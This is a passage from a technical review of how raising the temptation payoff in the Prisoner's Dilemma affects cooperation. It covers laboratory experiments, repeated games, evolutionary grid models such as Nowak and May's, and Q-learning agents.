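Among people who played all eight games, cooperation fell in every pair of games when T rose, by about 9 points on average for students and 11 for workers. Some of these drops are not significant on their own, but the overall effect of TEMPT is clear in both groups.

The students responded only modestly when the temptation gain tripled. A quarter defected in all eight games and 8 per cent cooperated in all eight, so the payoffs made no difference to a third of them. Some of those who changed their choice did the opposite of what was expected. In both groups, nearly a third of people cooperated at least once with T at 800 but defected in the matching game with T at 600.

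Part of the effect came through beliefs. People thought their partner was less likely to cooperate when T was higher, and those who expected less cooperation also cooperated less. Gächter and colleagues estimate that this accounts for 21 per cent of the effect of temptation among students and 15 per cent among workers. These estimates are valid only if nothing else influences both beliefs and choices. That is a strong assumption, since people may expect others to do whatever they would do themselves.

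In this experiment, moving from the high-EFF games to the low-EFF ones reduced students' cooperation by about 10 percentage points, slightly more than raising T did. For workers the drop was about 5 points, half the effect of raising T. The regression estimates for students, −0.41 for TEMPT and 0.25 for EFF, make temptation appear to matter more than efficiency because they are effects per unit of each index, and the eight games vary EFF by 0.40 but TEMPT by only 0.21.

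Among workers who each played one game, temptation had no significant effect on cooperation. Cooperation fell in the two pairs of games with P = 200 and rose in the two with P = 400, and the average change was close to zero. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 4, so a small effect is possible, but one as large as the 11-point fall among workers who played all eight games is unlikely.

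The analysis was also run with g instead of TEMPT. In the four high-EFF games, the one-game workers cooperated somewhat less when g was higher, but this effect was only weakly significant. There was no such effect in the low-EFF games.

Efficiency did matter to people who played one game. Their cooperation rate was about 8 points higher in the high-EFF games, where P was 200, than in the low-EFF games, where P was 400. The larger gain from mutual cooperation probably caused this difference, rather than the smaller exploitation loss in the high-EFF games. Gächter and colleagues also compared games that differed only in S, and found no significant change in cooperation in any group when the exploitation loss rose from 110 to 180 or from 220 to 360.

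K, which combines all the payoffs, predicts cooperation fairly well across the three groups. Cooperation is about 3 points higher for every 0.1 increase in K. Raising T from 5 to 5.5 in Axelrod's matrix lowers K by just under 0.04, so this relationship implies a fall of only about 1 point. An experimenter who showed each person one game would need tens of thousands of participants to detect a change that small.

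### Why seeing several games might matter

Gächter and colleagues favor an explanation based on salience, the tendency of a contrast to attract attention. Someone who has just seen T = 600 is likely to notice when it becomes 800, while someone who sees only the second game has no earlier value to compare it with. The researchers argue that because a high T appeals to self-interest, it has more influence when people notice it.

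There is other evidence that people compare games instead of judging each one separately. Feehan and Fatima report that, in Hristova and Grinberg (2005), cooperation in a game depended partly on the K of the other games people played around it. This finding concerns K, though, not T alone.

Salience is not a complete explanation, however. Even someone who plays once sees 800 next to 500 in the payoff table, and the control questions made them work through every outcome. It's also unclear why people would need to compare games to notice temptation but not efficiency. Gächter and colleagues suggest that many people dislike unequal outcomes, so the two equal ones, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, stand out. The difference between R and P would then be easy to notice in a single table. They call their explanations somewhat speculative because they didn't design the experiments to test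 them.

The participants may also have been trying to please the experimenters. If the payoffs keep changing and nothing else does, people might infer that they should change their choices too. Part of the temptation effect would then come from the design. But this wouldn't explain why people responded to T and not to S, which changed just as visibly.

Another possible explanation is that experience made people more sensitive to how much defecting pays. People cooperated less in later games even though they had not learned any results, so they seem to have learned something from playing several games, perhaps the case for defecting.

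The people who played once may also have paid less attention to the payoffs when guessing what their partner would do. The instructions called the two choices A and B, and the software varied which one meant cooperation. Most people in the one-game experiment seem to have expected their partner to choose A, whatever the payoffs were. If they weren't using the payoffs to predict their partner's choice, a higher T could hardly have made them more likely to expect defection, although it could still have tempted them to defect.

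The average effect might also be zero because people react in opposite ways. In Hashidate's model of altruism, a higher T makes altruists less willing to cooperate if they expect cooperation and more willing if they expect defection. If both expectations were common, the responses could cancel out. But the model doesn't explain why the same change in T reduced cooperation among people who saw all eight games.

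The one-game experiment changed the project's main conclusion. An earlier version, *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gaechter, Lee and Sefton, 2020), found that temptation had the largest effect and recommended curbing it as the most important way to improve cooperation. The 2024 version by Gächter and colleagues instead emphasises the gain from mutual cooperation, the only influence that appeared in all three of their experiments. Mengel recommends reducing risk, so closely related evidence on one-shot games has led to three different recommendations.

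The 2024 recommendation has the strongest support, but temptation still matters. Someone who moves to a job or contract with a higher T is more like the people who saw several games. The one-game experiment is a better guide for someone who faces a dilemma once and has nothing to compare it to.

### Repeated games with no fixed end

When people play repeatedly without knowing which round will be the last, the size of the payoffs has a clearer effect. Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 32 combinations of δ, g and l. Each person played several matches, each a complete repeated game with one partner. A few of the experiments used one-shot games for comparison.

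Dal Bó and Fréchette looked mainly at the first round of each match, before either player had seen the other's choice. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of cooperating in that round fell when each measure rose by one unit.

| | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 1 in g | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Rise of 1 in l | 6 | 8 | 14 |

Raising T from 5 to 5.5 in Axelrod's matrix adds 0.25 to g, which by these estimates would reduce first-round cooperation by about 2 points in the first match and 4 in the fifteenth. Not all the experiments in the 15 papers had fifteen matches, so the last column is based on fewer people, and its estimate for l is only weakly significant.

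The effect of δ grows with experience too, and much faster. In early experiments, each person played a single repeated game, and a longer expected future made only a modest difference. Dal Bó and Fréchette found the same in first matches. For a game with g and l both at 0.5, their estimates imply that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation by about 13 percentage points in the first match and 61 in the fifteenth.

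People appear to learn partly from their partners. Someone whose last partner opened with cooperation was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next match, usually with a different person. If a higher T makes a few more people defect at the start, their partners become more likely to defect in later matches, so the initial effect can grow. A one-shot experiment without feedback can't detect this growth.

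Behaviour also loosely follows the theoretical thresholds. The table gives the percentage of people who cooperated in the first round, depending on whether δ was high enough for grim trigger to be an equilibrium and for cooperation to be risk dominant.

| | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger is not an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| Grim trigger is an equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
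| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

Cooperation becomes uncommon among experienced players when theory rules it out, but only about half of them cooperate when theory allows it. Even risk dominance, the stricter condition, doesn't guarantee that most people will cooperate. Cooperation depends on how far the game is above the threshold. In the seventh match, 86 per cent cooperated in a game with δ = 0.875 and g and l both at 0.33. Only about a third did in another game with the same δ, a g of 0.5 and an l of 3.5. The temptation gain, g, is similar in the two games, but l, the loss from being exploited relative to the gain from mutual cooperation, is about ten times as large in the second.

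The basin of attraction of always defect, which measures how confident a player must be in the partner before cooperating is the better choice, explains most of this variation. Once Dal Bó and Fréchette control for the basin, δ, the two thresholds and experience, g has no significant effect, but the exploitation loss l still does. So in repeated play, the temptation payoff seems to work mainly by making cooperation riskier, as theory would predict. This analysis separates the effect of g from that of the basin only statistically, since g helps determine the basin and few of the experiments changed T alone.

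Dal Bó's 2005 experiment comes closer to separating the temptation gain from overall risk. In one matrix g is 0.83 and l is 1.17, and in the other they are swapped. Since g + l is 2 in both, K and the risk-dominance threshold are also the same in both. But the grim-trigger threshold is 0.45 in the first and 0.54 in the second. At δ = 0.5, mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium only in the first matrix, and Dal Bó observed more of it there. In the second, taking turns exploiting each other can still be an equilibrium, and there was some evidence that players did this.

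In 2014 Fréchette and Yuksel changed the payoffs partway through an experiment with δ = 0.75, so that mutual cooperation was no longer an equilibrium. Cooperation dropped quickly. Here, too, participants could compare the new payoffs with the old ones, but the change also affected how much they could gain from future cooperation.

The strategies people use also change with the payoffs. In a 2008 experiment by Dreber and colleagues with δ = 0.75, the estimated share of people who always defected rose from 30 per cent when g and l were both 1 to 64 per cent when both were 2. The share playing tit-for-tat fell from 40 to 15 per cent, and the share playing grim trigger fell from 21 to 7 per cent. Win-stay, lose-shift, the strategy most sensitive to T in theory, was not common in any of the experiments for which Dal Bó and Fréchette report strategies, even where g was as low as 0.09 and the strategy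 was easily an equilibrium.

The basin also helps explain play in games of known length, where selfish players should defect from the start whatever the payoffs. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that initial cooperation does depend on the payoffs and the length of the game, and that a version of the basin accounts for an important part of the effect. A higher T enlarges the basin, which may explain Mengel's finding about temptation in these games. In repeated-play experiments by Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (1999), cooperation was low and declined over time, but here too it was higher when players had more to gain from mutual cooperation.

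### Multiplying the stakes

Multiplying every payoff by ten makes the temptation gain, T − R, ten times as large in money but leaves g and l unchanged. In the available experiments, people generally don't cooperate less when payoffs are scaled up this way, although they would if they responded only to T − R in dollars.

Dal Bó and Fréchette checked whether cooperation depended on the scale of the payoffs or on a constant added to all of them, after controlling for g, l and δ. Neither had a significant effect in the first, seventh or fifteenth match. Kagel and Schley (2013) tested the size of the numbers directly by stating payoffs in cents instead of dollars, which also made no difference to cooperation.

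If people perceived temptation in percentages, cooperation should rise when a constant, such as 10 points, is added to every payoff. The lack of a significant effect favours g and l over Mengel's percentages, at least for repeated play. This evidence is fairly weak, because the constants varied between experiments that also differed in other ways.

Gächter and colleagues cite two studies of related games as evidence that higher stakes don't change the results of one-shot play much. Kocher and colleagues (2008) studied contributions to a shared fund in the laboratory, and Amir and colleagues (2012) ran similar games and trust games on Mechanical Turk. But Amir and colleagues' higher stakes were only $1, and in Gächter and colleagues' own main experiments the students earned about £4.80 on average and the workers about $3 to $5. We can't infer from such small amounts how people would respond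 to a temptation gain of a month's wages.

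## Populations that copy successful neighbours

The players in the last two sections respond directly to the payoffs, but in evolutionary models each player follows a fixed strategy until it copies someone who has earned more. Biologists interpret the copying as reproduction, and social scientists interpret it as imitation. T can change behaviour in these models only by changing who earns more than whom, which also depends on who meets whom and how players decide whom to copy.

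### When everyone can meet everyone

The simplest model has an infinitely large population whose members meet at random. Under replicator dynamics, a strategy spreads in proportion to its payoff advantage. If a share x of the population cooperates, that share changes at the rate

**−x(1 − x)[x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S)]**

The expression in square brackets is the expected gain from defecting, calculated from the actual share of cooperators instead of a player's belief about how likely the partner is to cooperate. It is positive in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so the share of cooperators falls towards zero whether T is 3.01 or 500.

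T affects only how fast cooperators decline. With R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, they fall from 90 to 10 per cent of the population in 4.4 time units at T = 4, and in 3.0 at T = 5. The effect of T weakens as cooperators become rare, because a defector earns T only when it meets a cooperator. Adding the same constant to T and R leaves the path unchanged, as *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals* (2013) notes for a more general case. Multiplying every payoff by ten only makes the decline ten times as fast.

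Replicator dynamics assumes that players meet enough partners to receive their average payoff before anyone copies. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, examine the opposite extreme, in which only one pair plays before each copying event. If both players have the same strategy, copying changes nothing, so R and P do not affect the outcome. Defection spreads because T is larger than S. It takes over even when R = 1, T = 0.75, S = 0.25 and P = 0.01, where cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does.

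### Nowak and May's grid

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that cooperators could survive if players met only their neighbours. Their model works as follows:

1. Each cell of a square grid contains a player who always cooperates or always defects.
2. Every player plays once with each of its eight neighbours and once with itself, and adds up the payoffs.
3. All players then switch at the same moment to the strategy of the highest scorer among those nine, which may be their own.

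Nowak and May set R = 1 and P = S = 0, which gives the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, and varied T, which they called b. Each player plays against its eight neighbours and itself. A cooperator's score is the number of cooperators among these nine players, and a defector's score is T times its number of cooperating neighbours. Nowak and May justified self-play by arguing that a cell might contain a whole family of animals. Self-play helps cooperators, who earn 1 from it while defectors earn nothing.

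Szabó and Fáth (2007), in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, derive the model's thresholds by comparing scores where large blocks of cooperators and defectors meet. With self-play included, the scores are:

| Player | Cooperators among the nine | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator deep inside a block | 9 | 9 |
| Cooperator on a flat edge | 6 | 6 |
| Defector on a flat edge | 3 | 3T |
| Defector at the corner of a defector block | 5 | 5T |

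A defector on a flat edge has cooperating neighbours that score 6 and defecting neighbours that score 3T. It switches to cooperation if 6 > 3T, so flat edges of cooperator blocks advance when T is below 2. At the corner of a defector block, the adjacent cooperators have a defecting neighbour that scores 5T and cooperating neighbours further from the corner that score 9. They switch to defection if 5T > 9, so the corner grows when T is above 1.8.

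When the temptation payoff is between 1.8 and 2, cooperators advance along straight edges while defectors spread at corners, and each advance creates new edges and corners. The grid never settles, but the average share of cooperators ends up nearly the same from almost any random start. A grid that starts with a single defector among cooperators produces a series of symmetrical patterns that EvoLudo, a website of interactive simulations, calls evolutionary kaleidoscopes.

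At lower values of T, defectors can remain confined to small clusters. With T = 1.3, a lone defector scores 8 × 1.3 = 10.4, so all eight neighbours copy it. The nine defectors then mostly face one another, and the highest score among them is 6.5. The eight new defectors each have a cooperating neighbour with 7 or 8 points, so they switch back to cooperating. Only the original defector remains, and the cycle repeats.

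### Why the outcome jumps

In this model, raising T usually has no effect. A defector with k cooperating neighbours scores kT and a cooperator scores a whole number m, so raising T changes which of them scores more only when T passes m/k. No possible value of m/k lies between 1.8 and 2, so grids with T = 1.81 and T = 1.99 go through the same sequence of patterns from the same start. Raising T from 1.79 to 1.81, however, lets defectors grow at corners.

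Physicists call these values critical temptations. Pereira and Martinez (2009), in *Pavlovian Prisoner's Dilemma in one-dimensional cellular automata*, give a formula that Durán and Mulet derived for players with z neighbours and no self-play:

**critical T = (z − n)/(z − n − m)**

Here z − n is the number of cooperators around a cooperator, and z − n − m is the number around a defector. With eight neighbours and n = 0, the critical values are 8/7, 8/6, 8/5 and 8/4, which come from comparing a cooperator surrounded by cooperators with a defector who has seven, six, five or four cooperating neighbours.

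These values depend on small details of the model. Without self-play, flat edges and corners both advance when T is between 1.6 and 1.67, instead of between 1.8 and 2. T = 1.7 is therefore above the range without self-play and below it with self-play. Exact ties can matter too. In simulations without self-play, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, found that the level of cooperation at T = 1.4 differed distinctly from the levels at 1.3999 and 1.4001. At 1.4, a defector with five cooperating neighbours scores exactly as much as a cooperator with seven.

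An experimenter who tested only a few values of T on such a grid could conclude that temptation has no effect or a large one, depending on the values they chose.

### The objection to updating everyone at once

Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993) that nature has no clock that makes all organisms act together. They started a 99 × 99 grid with a single defector in the middle. Updating all players together reproduced Nowak and May's patterns, but when players updated one at a time, the whole grid was defecting within about a hundred generations.

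The two thresholds suggest why. Cooperators need straight edges to advance, but updating the cells one by one makes the edges ragged. This creates corners, where defectors do well if T is above 1.8. Szabó and Fáth similarly find that irregular fronts favour defectors.

Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied that cooperation survives one-at-a-time updating for other values of T. According to *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009), they found that one-at-a-time and simultaneous updating give similar results for some values of T but different results when T is between 1.8 and 2. Roca and colleagues later tested both schemes on a wide range of two-player games, with four copying rules, and found that the choice of scheme rarely mattered much. When players copied the highest scorer, the only important differences were in some games of Chicken with a high T and a low S,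 close to Nowak and May's weak Prisoner's Dilemma.

Huberman and Glance were therefore right about the game they tested, but their result doesn't generalise well. *On Long-Term Species Coexistence in Five-Species Evolutionary Spatial Cyclic Games* (2024) still describes Nowak and May's patterns as simple artefacts of synchronous updating. This description is fair for the patterns, but less fair for the broader claim that neighbourhoods can protect cooperators. *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014) cites work by Newth and Cornforth in which asynchronous updating produced forms of cooperation that did not appear when all players updated together.

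Researchers can also get the order of updating wrong. *Our very first model*, a programming tutorial, shows how a natural-looking program can let a player switch strategy while keeping the payoff from its old one. The next player may then copy the new strategy because of points the old one earned.

The copying rule is a more serious problem for Nowak and May's conclusion. Roca and colleagues found that copying the highest scorer was the only rule they tested that substantially helped cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under rules with some randomness, cooperation did little better on a grid than in a well-mixed population. Christoph Hauert had earlier found that the benefit of a grid was almost independent of the rule, but his simulations ran for only 48 steps. Roca and colleagues found that populations of the size he used need well over a thousand steps to settle.

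### Copying with some randomness

The Fermi rule is a common way to add randomness. A player picks a neighbour at random and copies it with probability

**1/(1 + e^(−d/noise))**

where d is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's own. If the payoffs are equal, the probability is one half. If the noise level is 1 and the neighbour has earned 1 point more, it rises to 73 per cent. A player can also copy a neighbour who has done worse, with a probability of 27 per cent if the neighbour is 1 point behind. (Physicists usually write the noise level as K, which has nothing to do with Rapoport's K.)

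This rule depends on the payoffs only through d/noise. Multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies d by ten, which has the same effect as dividing the noise by ten. In the example, either change raises the probability of copying the neighbour with the higher payoff from 73 to more than 99.99 per cent. The scale of the payoffs therefore matters here, even though changing it leaves g and l the same. A modeller who takes a noise level from a study with R = 1 and uses it with payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 almost removes the effect of the noise.

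Other copying rules respond differently to a change of unit or zero point. The table applies to grids where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Under proportional imitation, a player copies a better-paid neighbour with a probability proportional to the payoff difference divided by the largest possible difference. Under the Moran rule, the probability that a player copies a given neighbour is proportional to that neighbour's payoff, and the probability that it keeps its own strategy is proportional to its own payoff.

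| Copying rule | Every payoff multiplied by 10 | 10 added to every payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the highest scorer | No change | No change |
| Proportional imitation | No change | No change |
| Moran | No change | Payoff differences matter less |
| Fermi | Same as a tenth of the noise | No change |

The effect of T is also smoother with the Fermi rule. Cooperation on the grid falls continuously to zero as T approaches a critical value, and it falls fastest near that value. Szabó and Fáth report that the share of cooperators is roughly proportional to the 0.58 power of the distance between T and the critical value, so halving that distance cuts cooperation by about a third. The critical value can be very low. In their example with eight neighbours, no self-play and a noise level of 0.1, cooperators are close to extinction at T = 1.036.

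### When raising T also lowers S

Nowak and May's results depended heavily on their choice of the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, in which S stays at zero as T rises. In Pinheiro and Santos's form of the donation game, S is 1 − T, so it falls as T rises.

Including all four payoffs in the scores shows how much this matters. A cooperator on a flat edge scores 6R + 3S, and the defector opposite scores 3T + 6P. A defector at a corner scores 5T + 4P, and a cooperator deep inside a block scores 9R. In terms of g and l, the temptation gain and exploitation loss relative to the cooperation gain, the thresholds become:

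| Event on the grid | General condition | Weak Prisoner's Dilemma | Donation game with S = 1 − T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat edges of cooperators advance | g + l < 1 | T < 2 | T < 1.5 |
| Corners of defector blocks grow | g > 0.8 | T > 1.8 | T > 1.8 |

In the donation game, cooperators stop advancing along flat edges at T = 1.5, and corners start to grow only at T = 1.8, so no value of T produces both. At T = 1.7, cooperators still advance along flat edges in the weak game but not in the donation game, and this difference is due entirely to S.

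Cooperators advance along flat edges exactly when Rapoport's K is above one half, which depends only on the sum of g and l. Whether defectors advance at corners depends on g alone. Both can happen only if l is below 0.2, so the famous shifting patterns require a game in which an exploited cooperator loses very little. Axelrod's matrix, with g = 1 and l = 0.5, doesn't meet this condition, and under it defectors advance at corners but cooperators can't advance along flat edges.

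Pereira and Martinez's own model also changes S along with T. Its players use a version of win-stay, lose-shift, keeping their strategy if their total payoff is positive and switching otherwise. P is −R and S is −T, which makes g and l equal, so this too is a donation game. With R = 1 and eight neighbours, raising T past 5/3 gives defectors with three cooperating neighbours a positive total, so they keep defecting. Cooperators with five cooperating neighbours start to switch, but only because S falls as T rises. Defection never takes over in this model, since players surrounded by defectors lose points and switch.

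### How far scaled dilemma strengths can be trusted

The thresholds on Nowak and May's grid support Wang and colleagues' case for comparing studies by g and l. The matrices 4-3-2-1 and 7-6-1-0 have the same T − R and P − S but give opposite results on the grid. With the first, where g and l are both 1, defectors grow at corners and cooperators can't advance. With the second, where both are 0.2, cooperators advance along flat edges and the corners of defector blocks don't grow. *Information content of coevolutionary game landscapes* (2018) uses the same scaling to make different social dilemmas easier to analyse together.

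The scaling is less reliable when copying is noisy. Under the Fermi rule, two matrices with the same g and l can produce different results if R − P is 2 in one and 20 in the other. To compare such studies, a researcher also needs to divide the noise level by R − P.

Adding a constant to every payoff can also change the results on networks where some players have many more neighbours than others. Most models add up a player's payoffs from all its neighbours, so if a modeller adds 1 to every payoff, a player with 20 neighbours gains 20 points and a player with two gains 2. This makes the well-connected player more attractive to copy, whatever its strategy. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009) tested this effect in simulations with 4,900 players in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*. In Chicken, adding or subtracting 1 noticeably changed the level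 of cooperation on highly uneven networks. After the subtraction, these networks had less cooperation than a regular grid, although modellers often credit them with promoting cooperation. They report the same sensitivity in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and none on regular grids.

Averaging each player's payoffs would solve the problem, but it would also remove the advantage of having many neighbours. Luthi and colleagues instead subtract the payoff that a player can guarantee itself, which is P in a Prisoner's Dilemma, before adding up the payoffs. Economists' normalised matrix already has P = 0, so simulations that use it don't need this subtraction. But results from a study that added up raw 5-3-1-0 payoffs on an uneven network are not comparable with results from one that used the normalised version, even though g and l are identical.

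Xia and Wang (2015), in *Is the universal scaling for the dilemma strength still available in populations*, also asked whether the scaling holds on uneven networks, which Wang and colleagues had left out of their claim. Németh and Takács had described a "paradox of cooperation benefits" in a model where players are more likely to meet others like themselves, and Wang and colleagues used the scaled strengths to resolve it. RECENS, the Hungarian research group behind the original article, replied in *Cikkünket tárgyalja a Physics of Life Reviews folyóirat* (2015) that the paradox disappears only because the scaling reduces four payoffs to two parameters, a simplification the article had already criticised.

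For well-mixed populations and regular grids, g and l are still the best basis for comparison.

### Changing one payoff at a time

Changing a single payoff can have surprising effects when players compare their earnings with an expectation. In *Cooperation and Self-Regulation in a Model of Agents Playing Different Games*, Fort (2003) simulated 1,000 agents who met in random pairs. Each agent adjusted its own probability of cooperating instead of copying others. It calculated what it should earn on average if its partner cooperated with the same probability, and kept that probability if it earned at least that much. If it earned less, it became less cooperative after cooperating and more cooperative after defecting.

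Fort varied the payoffs one at a time around R = 0, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 5. Cooperation rose when S rose or T fell, as one would expect. But it also rose when P rose or R fell.

This happens because P and R affect what agents expect as well as what they earn. At P = 5, an agent that defects on a cooperator and receives 3 points is disappointed if its own probability of cooperating is below 0.35. Raising P to 6 increases its expected earnings, so agents with probabilities up to 0.42 are disappointed. Since they have just defected, disappointment makes them more cooperative. Lowering R has its effect mainly by reducing what cooperators expect. With R = 1, an exploited cooperator that receives 1 point is disappointed unless it always cooperates. With R = 0, it is disappointed only if its probability of cooperating is below 0.76, so fewer exploited cooperators turn towards defection.

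These payoffs do not form a Prisoner's Dilemma, because P is the highest and R the lowest. Fort found that in true Prisoner's Dilemmas the average probability of cooperating settles at either one half or zero. For games that meet the efficiency condition, Fort's formula gives one half when T + S is at least 2P, and zero otherwise. With R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, raising T from 3.5 to 5 increases this probability from zero to one half. With the higher T, agents expect more than they get from mutual defection, so they keep trying to cooperate.

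## Agents that learn from rewards

Fort's agents compare their own earnings with an expectation and ignore what anyone else earns. Computer scientists study many such methods under the name reinforcement learning. An agent acts, receives a payoff (usually called a reward) and revises its estimate of how good that action was. It doesn't need to see the payoff table or even know that it has a partner. T therefore influences the agent only when the agent receives it, by defecting while its partner cooperates.

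### Where T enters the calculation

A common method is Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of Q-values, one for each action in each state. A state is whatever the agent observes before choosing, such as both players' last moves. The Q-value estimates the total discounted payoff from taking an action now and choosing well afterwards. After each round the agent updates a single entry, for the state it was in and the action it took. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, give the rule as

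**new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (payoff + δ × highest Q in the next state)**

Here δ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far the agent moves its estimate towards the latest result. (This α is unrelated to the one in Hashidate's model of altruism.) The agent usually takes the action with the higher Q-value, but with a small probability ε it picks at random, so that it keeps trying both. Researchers call this ε-greedy choice.

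When an agent defects on a cooperator, each extra point of T raises its estimate for defecting in that state by α. T can later affect the estimates for moves that lead to that state, if defecting has the highest Q-value there. But an agent whose partner never cooperates never receives T, so the size of T doesn't affect what it learns.

Suppose an agent plays with Axelrod's payoffs against a partner who uses win-stay, lose-shift, with δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. After a round of mutual cooperation, continuing to cooperate is worth 30 points. If the agent defects instead, it earns T, then both players defect for 1 point each, and then cooperation resumes. This sequence is worth T + 0.9 + 0.81 × 30, or T + 25.2. At T = 5 it is worth 30.2, slightly more than continuing to cooperate.

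Suppose the agent correctly estimates the value of cooperating as 30 but starts with an estimate of 28 for defecting, so it defects only when it explores. At T = 5, the first exploratory defection raises the estimate for defecting to 0.9 × 28 + 0.1 × 30.2, or 28.22. After 23 such defections the estimate passes 30, and the agent starts to defect on purpose. At T = 5.5 this takes 13 defections. At T = 4.5 defecting is worth 29.7, so the estimate never reaches 30. T therefore affects both whether the agent learns to defect and how quickly.

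### When the units matter

If a researcher multiplies every payoff and every starting Q-value by ten, all later Q-values are also ten times as large. The ranking of the actions stays the same, so an ε-greedy agent given the same random numbers makes exactly the same moves. Adding 10 to every payoff also leaves the moves unchanged, provided the researcher adds 10/(1 − δ) to every starting Q-value.

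Researchers who change the payoffs don't always change the starting Q-values, though. Suppose an agent with only one state starts both Q-values at zero, has a learning rate of 0.1 and defects against a defector in the first round. With Axelrod's payoffs it earns 1 point, and its estimate for defecting rises to 0.1. The estimate for cooperating is still zero, so the agent keeps defecting until it explores. If the researcher subtracts 5 from every payoff, the same round gives −4, the estimate for defecting falls to −0.4 and the agent tries cooperating next. Starting values of zero are now optimistic, because no payoff in the matrix is above zero. Whichever action the agent tries, its estimate tends to fall below the other action's, so the agent switches. The two matrices have the same g and l, but the agents explore quite differently at first.

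In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) shift their payoffs so that agents start without a bias towards cooperation or defection. Their 32 agents play a donation game in which the benefit is five times the cost, so T, R, P and S are 5, 4, 0 and −1. The researchers subtract 2 from each payoff and divide by ten, which gives 0.3, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.3. They explain that untrained agents then divide evenly between cooperative and defective strategies because R + P and T + S are both zero. Dividing by ten keeps the training of the agents' neural networks numerically stable.

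This recentring works only for donation games. Subtracting a constant from every payoff can bring both R + P and T + S to zero only if the two sums are already equal, which means that g equals l. In Axelrod's matrix, R + P is 4 and T + S is 5, so a researcher who wanted an even start would need another method.

Some agents choose by softmax instead of taking the action with the higher Q-value. Their probability of defecting follows the same formula as the Fermi rule for copying neighbours, with d as the Q-value of defecting minus that of cooperating, and a temperature in place of the noise. The scale of the payoffs therefore affects how often these agents defect too. Weng and Lee test their trained agents at a temperature of 0.1, with payoffs for which R − P is 1. If the Q-value of defecting is 0.1 higher than that of cooperating, their agents defect 73 per cent of the time. With Axelrod's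 payoffs, R − P is 2, so the same normalised difference is 0.2 points, and at the same temperature the agents would defect 88 per cent of the time.

Neural networks make learning depend on the payoffs' units in another way. An agent with many possible states often estimates Q-values with a network instead of keeping a table, and the size of its errors determines how it adjusts the network. Weng and Lee limit the size of each adjustment and use a measure of error that gives less weight to very large mistakes. Both settings suit payoffs of a certain size. Multiplying the payoffs by ten without changing the settings would change how the network learns, even though g and l would stay the same.

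### When cooperation survives constant exploration

Many studies gradually phase out exploration, so agents eventually settle on a strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, keep it constant. They are interested in whether pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices high, and such algorithms probably need to keep exploring because markets change. Their two agents remember both players' last moves and never settle permanently on a strategy, so Meylahn and Schäfer examine how much of the time the agents spend on cooperative ones.

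With this memory, three strategies can be equilibria when both agents use them: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. Meylahn and Schäfer reason that an agent abandons a strategy when random fluctuations reverse the order of its two Q-values in some state. A strategy should therefore last longer if the gap between those values is large even in its weakest state. With almost no exploration, the smallest gaps are

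- **P − S**, the exploitation loss, for always defect;
- **δ(R − P) − (T − R)** for win-stay, lose-shift, which is the cost of one round of punishment minus the gain from defecting.

In the calculation about fluctuating estimates, win-stay, lose-shift has the larger gap when δ is above g + l. Under the same condition, it also does better than always defect against a partner equally likely to use either strategy.

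Exploration makes T matter more. A partner who always defects now cooperates by accident with probability ε/2, so the gap for always defect becomes (ε/2)(T − R) + (1 − ε/2)(P − S). This is the expected gain from defecting, with ε/2 as the probability that the partner cooperates. Raising T therefore makes constant defection more stable, as well as making win-stay, lose-shift less so. The full boundary predicts that cooperative strategies dominate when

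**δ > 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)])**

Dividing the numerator and denominator by T − S leaves only ε and Rapoport's K. Raising T by a point moves the boundary just as lowering S by a point does, so the boundary doesn't distinguish greed from fear. The table gives the minimum δ for R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A value of 1 or more means the boundary predicts defection however patient the agents are.

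| T | Almost no exploration | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 3.25 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 2.02 | 2.88 |

The range of T that permits cooperation is narrow. At δ = 0.85 and ε = 0.1, the boundary predicts cooperation only up to T = 3.3. In the standard theory, which has no exploration, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium at that δ up to T = 4.7, and grim trigger is one up to about T = 14. But grim trigger is of little use to agents that keep exploring, because a single accidental defection ends cooperation. It rarely appeared in the simulations. With Axelrod's payoffs, the boundary predicts that defection dominates at every δ.

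Meylahn and Schäfer tested the boundary on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, δ, learning rate and exploration rate, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. They fixed T at 1 and S at 0 and varied R and P, which covers every Prisoner's Dilemma up to a change of units. They used the boundary to predict whether cooperative strategies would take up more than half the time that the agents spent on the five most common strategies. They scored the predictions with the macro F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95, where a perfect predictor scores 1 and one that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5.

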